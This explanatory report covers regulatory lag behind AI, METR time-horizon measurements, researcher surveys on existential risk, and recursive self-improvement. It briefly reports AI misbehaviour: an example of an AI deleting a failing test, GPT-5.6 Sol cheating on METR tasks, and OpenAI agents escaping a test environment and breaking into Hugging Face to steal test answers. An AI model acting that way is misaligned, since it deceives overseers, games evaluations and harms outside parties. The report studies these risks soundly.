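# How AI researchers and policymakers engage with long-run safety, and why regulation trails the technology

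## What it means for attention and regulation to lag behind AI

Long-run AI safety concerns whether artificial intelligence much more capable than today's will stay under human control, and whether it could cause human extinction. Some people who build the most advanced systems think both dangers are real. Much of the wider research field spends little time on them, and governments have tended to write AI rules after the systems had reached the public. The claims about research and regulation are separate, and either could be true without the other, though critics often combine them into one complaint that society is failing to keep up with AI.

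The first is about attention. It compares how much of their time, money and argument researchers and policymakers give to long-run questions with how much those questions deserve. Anyone can count papers, grants or hours of parliamentary debate, but it is harder to judge how much attention the questions deserve, and a low count is a gap only if the risk is large enough to merit more. A researcher who read the arguments and found them weak is not neglecting the questions by working on something else, such as medical imaging.

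The second claim is about how far regulation lags behind what the technology can do. This is easier to check, because laws have dates. But a government can legislate on AI quickly and still leave out long-run safety, for instance by covering only privacy and hiring discrimination. A legislature can also hold many hearings on human extinction without passing any laws.

### Terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also happen without killing anyone, if people permanently lost the ability to decide anything important.

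Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. If a programmer asks an AI to make a failing test pass and it deletes the test, that is a small alignment failure. The long-run worry is that the same kind of failure could occur in systems that people can no longer correct.

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general AI models at a given time, and to the few companies that build them. A model drops out of the category when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed, so a law about frontier AI needs a way to specify which models it covers.

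The "pacing problem" is legal scholars' term for the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave an influential statement of it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technologies were developing ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them were, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, regulations become difficult to revise, and courts move very slowly. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under increasingly obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

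In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, written for the American Academy of Actuaries, Srivathsan Karanai Margan points out that rules normally come after inventions, since nobody can sensibly regulate something that doesn't exist yet. Margan uses "pacing problem" only for a lag that has become unreasonable. Whether a lag is unreasonable is a judgement, so people who agree on how long it lasted can still disagree about whether there is a problem.

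### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag is the time from a technology's arrival, or the first credible warning about it, to the enforcement of rules that address it. It helps to split this period into noticing a problem, deciding what to do, putting rules into force and enforcing them, because different things go wrong at each stage.

Some of the delay in noticing is deliberate. Regulators often wait for a technology to mature, as Margan describes, because many promising inventions fail and writing rules for them would waste effort. Other delays are unintended, because officials have dozens of technologies to consider and can't give one more attention without giving others less. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that many regulators lack the expertise to assess what developers have built, and that rules often emerge only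 after significant harm. Waiting for harm is workable when the harm is limited and people can learn from it. It troubles people who take the long-run risks seriously because nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

Politics can delay the decision to regulate, through the deadlocked legislatures Marchant describes and through disputes over jurisdiction. A self-driving car, for example, combines robotics, software and road transport, so several agencies may each have a claim to it. Margan describes how companies can also influence the decision by expanding quickly in legal grey areas until their users form a lobby and a ban becomes politically impractical. This strategy is nicknamed "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber. Such entrenchment is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows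 its effects.

Nanotechnology seems to show how long this stage can last. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled that some participants in discussions fifteen years earlier had insisted on binding law for the field, and that the United States still had no law specific to it. He took this as a reason to rely on soft law, meaning standards, codes and pledges that a state cannot directly enforce. But the United States would also have no such law if legislators had concluded that existing law was good enough, so its absence alone does not show that regulation lagged.

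After a legislature passes a law, an agency usually has to fill in the details. Under the American notice-and-comment procedure, officials may spend months or years on a first draft, then publish it, collect objections, revise it and issue the final rule. Legislatures also commonly give companies a grace period to comply. Officials following the traditional approach try to write rules that will never need changing, which makes each one slower to produce and harder to correct. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) recommends that Europe let an executive body amend the list of things a law covers, subject to objection by the elected institutions. This saves time but reduces democratic control somewhat.

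Regulation still lags after a rule is passed if nobody checks compliance, and enforcement can take years more. Currie and colleagues describe agencies that lack the skills to audit complex AI systems and that act slowly, after the fact, and in separate jurisdictions that do not always coordinate. Companies can also contest penalties in court.

### When the clock starts

Suppose engineers invent a technology in 2000, a respected scientist warns about it in 2004, a hundred million people are using it by 2012, and a law takes effect in 2015. The lag can be measured from any of the first three events. Society had fifteen years in total to respond, the authorities had some reason to act for eleven, and the public lived with widespread use and no rules for three.

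Regulatory lag measured from the start of mass use gets longer when products spread faster, even if legislators work as fast as before. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half, according to Verfassungsblog, while ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, took two months. Legislators used to have several years between a product's launch and its mass adoption, but that period could shrink to weeks.

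Measuring the lag from the first warning gives the most damning result, but it is also the easiest measure to abuse. Most technologies attract warnings, and people remember the ones that came true. Someone who picks out the earliest correct warning decades later can make almost any government look slow. A fair measurement depends on whether the warning was credible given the evidence at the time and specific enough to suggest a rule.

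### METR's time horizon

Comparing the pace of regulation with that of AI requires dates for the legal changes and a measure of what AI can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person.

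Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a second or so. One of about an hour asked for a program to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, and one of eight hours asked for a large speed-up of a financial testing tool. The researchers recorded over 800 human attempts and ran each AI model about eight times on each task. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

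p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h, the horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

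GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

Progress since then looks faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023. A correction in March 2026 changed the figure to 129 days, a little over four months, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports from METR's data. Forecasters who relied on the older trend have fared badly this year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from about five, and she already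 thought her forecast much too conservative, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

On November 20, 2026, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains for some abilities and weaker results where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

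METR's time-horizon measurements have become less reliable as models improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the 228-task suite has few tasks that long. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure. The growth rate is more certain than any single model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

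### How far capability moves while a law is in the making

If AI capability on some measure doubles every d months and a law takes L months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the law is in place, because L/d doublings occur in that time.

| Time to make the law | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
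| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

In the last row, drafters start work when the best models succeed at one-hour tasks half the time. When the law applies three years later, the models' horizon has grown to 35 hours at the slower rate, which is most of a working week, or 512 hours at the faster rate, about three months of full-time work.

Small changes in d have a large effect on growth. Across METR's interval of 104 to 158 days, growth over 36 months ranges from about 1,500-fold to about 120-fold. Speeding up the legislature matters just as much. Halving L reduces growth to its square root, so at d = 4, growth is 23-fold for an 18-month law and 512-fold for a 36-month law.

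Recent history gives a rough check. METR's revised estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is about 17 hours. That is roughly a 300-fold increase in 37 months, though the second figure lies just beyond the range METR trusts.

How much harm a model can do depends on what it is good at, who has access to it, what safeguards surround it and whether it does what people intend. The horizon captures only part of the first, so its growth does not imply that AI became 300 times more dangerous. A tenfold rise in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3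 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may therefore have required relatively little improvement in ability.

The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long the model can be left alone with a job, as METR (2026) explained in a January note. The model usually works much faster than the person would. Most employers would need better odds, and at 80% success the horizons of recent models are roughly four to ten times shorter. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at 80% success. That is a serious objection to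 reading the numbers literally, but less so to the trend, since a horizon 33 times shorter than forecast would reach the forecast length after about five more doublings. However, Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts.

The formula also doesn't measure whether the law is out of date, which depends on how the law was written. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release applies to a 500-hour model as well as to a one-hour model, although the tests themselves will need replacing. A rule that lists particular uses goes out of date faster. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, for example, did not define general-purpose AI. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that general legal principles serve new technology better than laws made specially for it. Currie and colleagues think that argument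 no longer holds for AI, partly because one system can be harmless as a customer-service chatbot and risky as a source of mental health advice. Their example counts against sorting systems into fixed categories, but much less against a broad duty of care, which would still apply when the chatbot's use changed.

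## What AI researchers say about long-run risk, and why many set it aside

AI researchers are an obvious group to ask whether long-run safety deserves more attention, but their answers seem to conflict. In one large survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. In a larger survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The field can look alarmed or calm depending on which figure someone quotes.

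### Three surveys

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 the team asked them to suppose that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

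Each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The first asked for the chance that AI would ever cause such an outcome, the second for the chance that it would do so within 100 years, and the third for the chance that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%, respectively. The third should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that researchers are not firmly committed to these estimates.

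The answers are also dated. The researchers gave them seven months after GPT-4's release, and the time horizons of the best models have since grown from minutes to many hours.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Most of the 3,718 people who answered described harms more immediate than extinction. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, incorrect or inappropriate use in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and lost jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, and alignment and control in 4.0%. Overall, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

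To find out which beliefs lie behind such views, Severin Field asked 111 people to rate nine statements for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a weapon.

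| Survey | Date | People invited | Answers analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | Published January 2025 | 1,090, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | 111 | 10% |

### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

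The 3% is the share of people who named extinction as their top worry, while the 5% is a median probability. Imagine 1,000 researchers who all put the chance of extinction at 5% and are nearly certain that AI will flood the world with convincing fakes. All of them could reasonably name the fakes as their top worry, so none would name extinction even though everyone gave it a 5% chance. If instead 30 of the 1,000 were sure of extinction and the rest gave it no chance, 3% would name it as their top worry and the median probability would be zero.

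The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. One researcher, who did most of this work by hand, wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Answers about alignment and control, human disempowerment, superintelligence and unspecified safety fears went into four separate categories. Adding those to existential risk gives 12%, more than any single category in the survey, though this is a slight overestimate if some answers fell into more than one of them. For a fair comparison, worries about how people use AI should also be merged, and those come to nearly 25%. Long-run risk is a minority concern whether the figure is 3% or 12%, but 3% is a low estimate of how many researchers have it foremost in mind.

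### Objections to the surveys

Critics of the AI Impacts survey say its questions produced its result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the 20,000 researchers invited. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts itself focuses on existential risk, and that asking experts for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Asking for a probability also leaves no room for a researcher who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to ask about.

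Forecasts in this survey depend on how the question is worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why they are almost 70 years apart. Estimates of small probabilities may be just as sensitive to wording. In another team's experiment, people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual kind of question.

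Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that four differently worded questions about extinction-level outcomes all had medians of 5% or 10%, and that other researchers have yet to repeat the lightning result. On sponsorship, she replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please funders, and that much of it went to respondents. Another worry is that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. Grace notes that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, also had a median of 5%.

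That is a good answer to the objection that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it also raises doubts about what the number means. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may be closer to a guess than to an expert judgement. Five percent is a natural thing to write for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Still, AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought was not associated with dismissing the risk.

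Low response rates are a problem for all three surveys, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. AI Impacts had a higher response rate, partly because it offered each participant $50. It also looked up non-respondents to see how they differed, and found, for instance, that women were about a third less likely than average to take part.

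If researchers whose top worry is extinction were only half as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%, which is still small. The AI Impacts median is more sensitive to response bias. There, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If such people were more than about 40% likelier than others to respond, the true median would be below 5%. Grace's evidence from people who had barely considered the subject makes so large a bias unlikely, but a median of 3% or 4% would not be very surprising.

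### Newer answers

In the most recent expert estimates, the risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts put the chance by 2030 much lower, at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one.

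These numbers cannot extend the AI Impacts series, because a tenth of humanity dying is a much lower bar than extinction, and a panel of AI experts is a different group from authors at AI conferences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower bar, under which a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of them. Because the definitions differ, those estimates are not directly comparable with the 1% figure.

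*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Such automation is the first step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Because the interviewers chose prominent people, the answers don't show how common these views are in the field.

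In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which suggested that the wider field had become much more worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster. The two results cannot be compared directly because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and someone can want the few most advanced projects to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical AI. The November survey therefore does not show that opinion has shifted, since that would require asking a similar sample of researchers the same question twice.

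AI Impacts asked researchers almost the same questions again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still describes the results as coming soon.

### Why researchers work on other things

Many more researchers support safety research than do it. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 70% of those who answered the question said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016. Only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents whose professional focus is reducing existential risk from AI. The survey defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, so a project to make a hiring program less biased would count. A tally of safety papers by that definition would overstate the attention that long-run questions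 receive.

The same survey may help explain why so few researchers work on the problem. It described an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most respondents (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

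Some researchers may set long-run risk aside because they think it is far off, but distance is probably not the main reason. If it were, concern should grow as the expected date gets closer, and between 2022 and 2023 it did not. The AI Impacts forecast for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, the median stayed at 5%, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose only from 68% to 70%. The 2023 round covered six venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Distance may still explain some of the lack of concern. It fits the 42% in Field's survey who said AGI was too distant to worry about, and a survey of 475 AAAI members, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to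 produce AGI.

Expecting AGI doesn't reliably make people cautious, either. Among the UCL respondents, those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 29% of the whole sample wanted this speed of development and four in ten did not.

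Others see AI as a tool, which would make losing control of it a strange idea. Of Field's respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the other and to think the catastrophic risks were overstated. One wrote that today's language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey seem to have had a similar doubt. Of the survey's eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not.

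These researchers doubt that AIs would seek power, which is a central premise of the best-known argument for extinction. They have a view about the question, which might be wrong, so it would be odd to call them inattentive. About half of Field's respondents (51%) thought that sufficiently advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The survey can't establish which belief came first. Some people may have decided that the risk was exaggerated and then found the tool view appealing.

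### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Field's preferred explanation is that many researchers don't know the arguments. The survey asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

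The abstract of Field's paper understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, two groups the paper doesn't separate. So at least 37% had heard of the idea, and the true figure is higher if anyone in the 63% had. It was still much less familiar than logistic regression, a basic statistical method that all but 2% knew something about.

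The link between familiarity and concern does not show that one causes the other. Someone who starts to worry about losing control of AI will probably read about it and pick up the vocabulary. Something else, such as having friends who work on safety, could also cause both. The sample makes the cause harder to identify, because Field recruited most of the safety researchers in it through an AI safety fellowship programme. They made up about 9% of respondents, or about ten people, and were far less likely than the others to think the risks were overstated. Because they know the terms from their work, this small group could account for much of the correlation even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else's concern.

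In any case, the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in the belief.

Field ran an experiment to test whether learning the arguments changes minds. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. The passages were Russell's summary of the alignment problem; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Bill Joy's warning about several technologies; and, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

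This counts a little against the unfamiliarity explanation, though the test was small. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect would be likely to show up. Reading an excerpt for five minutes also doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. Perhaps the most informative result is that 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to the idea without being familiar with the term. Asking whether people know a term can miss those who have thought the matter through in their own words.

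### Past forecasts, careers and distrust

Some researchers may discount warnings because earlier predictions about AI failed. The direct evidence for this is a few comments. One of Field's respondents said the reading smelled of the thinking in Ray Kurzweil's books, which extrapolated from the growth of computing power to human-level AI. Researchers' own forecasts have also moved later. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016, and respondents to its later surveys placed 15 of them further into the future than the 2016 respondents had. This would be a decent reason for caution about any forecast, but not for optimism. AI can also progress faster than forecast. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 proved too slow within about two months.

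Career incentives may also influence researchers, though none of these surveys measured them. A researcher who raises a benchmark score has a clear result that reviewers can check, but someone who studies how to control systems that don't exist yet has to argue that the problem is real before anyone can judge the solution. If this discourages people, many would want more safety research but few would do it, which is what AI Impacts found. The same pattern would appear if researchers thought the work suited someone else. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence on what happens to people's careers when they switch to safety. The closest these surveys come to outside pressure is the UCL survey's finding that most respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

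There is much better evidence that researchers give priority to more immediate harms. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. However, for each scenario on the list, including a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, more than 30% chose one of those ratings. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise ranked false information and the centralisation of power among the most important risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers can evidently worry about both immediate and long-run harms, but their working hours are limited, so those who put misinformation first may spend no time on alignment even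 if they think it important.

The last explanation is distrust of the people who raise the alarm. Dietterich's refusal to take part is one example. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined its survey explain why, and 2 of the 12 who replied objected to the possible consequences of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI or a loss of attention to "systemic problems". The distrust may be more widespread, since 55% of respondents in 2023 said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves criticize AI safety as a field, saying it has put speculative risks ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones.

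Yet this distrust doesn't seem to extend to safety work in general. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that such work often slows important progress and wastes time, and industry researchers in the survey agreed slightly less than academics did.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

Many researchers would deny that they have neglected anything. They would say they know how these systems work, have weighed the possible harms, and rank extinction low because it belongs there. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar argument. They borrow a phrase from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. A normal technology can do a great deal of damage, but the damage comes mainly from how people deploy it, who owns it, and who bears its burdens,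 so society can study and reduce the harms as it has with other technologies.

The UCL results suggest that AI researchers take the technology's harms seriously. Two thirds of respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, and about a quarter or fewer would let companies train models on any public text or images without restriction. From a list of possible harms, they chose the same top three as the British public: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues think that policymakers should work on risks like these, which already concern the public, instead of speculating about future ones. If they are right, the low count for existential risk reflects a low risk, and the gap in attention seems large mostly because a few people are so vocal about it.

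They support this with an idea from the sociology of science, that people one step removed from a technology tend to be more certain about it than those who work on it directly. If so, people who confidently predict doom or utopia should be trusted least. But researchers can be uncertain about a technology without being confident that it is safe. The AI Impacts respondents were very uncertain, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

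It is also debatable who is closest to the technology. More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, but a few companies build the most capable models. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers took explosive growth more seriously. They may know something that academics don't, but they also have a financial interest in believing that their work will change the world, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn against relying on people with such stakes.

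The surveys partly support the normal-technology reply. Many researchers have reasons for their priorities, and those who doubt that AI will ever seek power really do disagree with the case for concern. But asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show whether they considered the others and rejected them. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought Russell's problem very important and wanted more safety research, which is evidence against the idea that the field has examined long-run risk and dismissed it. Most did not, however, rate the problem as more worth working on now than other problems in AI. That is a judgement about timing, made in 2023, when their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

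## Why worried employees of AI companies keep building

Many people at the companies that build the most capable AI worry about its long-run risks, but development continues. In 2026, more than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow AI development, and a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Only a few of the worried employees have publicly resigned.

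### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the 2026 warnings concerned recursive self-improvement, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good explained in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also uses "recursive self-improvement" for cases where the gains soon fizzle out and no explosion follows.

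AI already does much of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. People are also losing track of what the AI produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

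This leads to an explosion if the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find. Researchers measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest model, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. If r is 0.8, they take about 14, 17 and 20 months, and progress keeps slowing.

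Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But experiments need computing power, a training run can last three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The evidence on whether computing power would limit progress is mixed, and there is almost none on which tasks will be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion in AI progress but are probably getting close. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to automate AI research.

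### Pacing the Frontier

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

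The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a slightly higher count the day after publication. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

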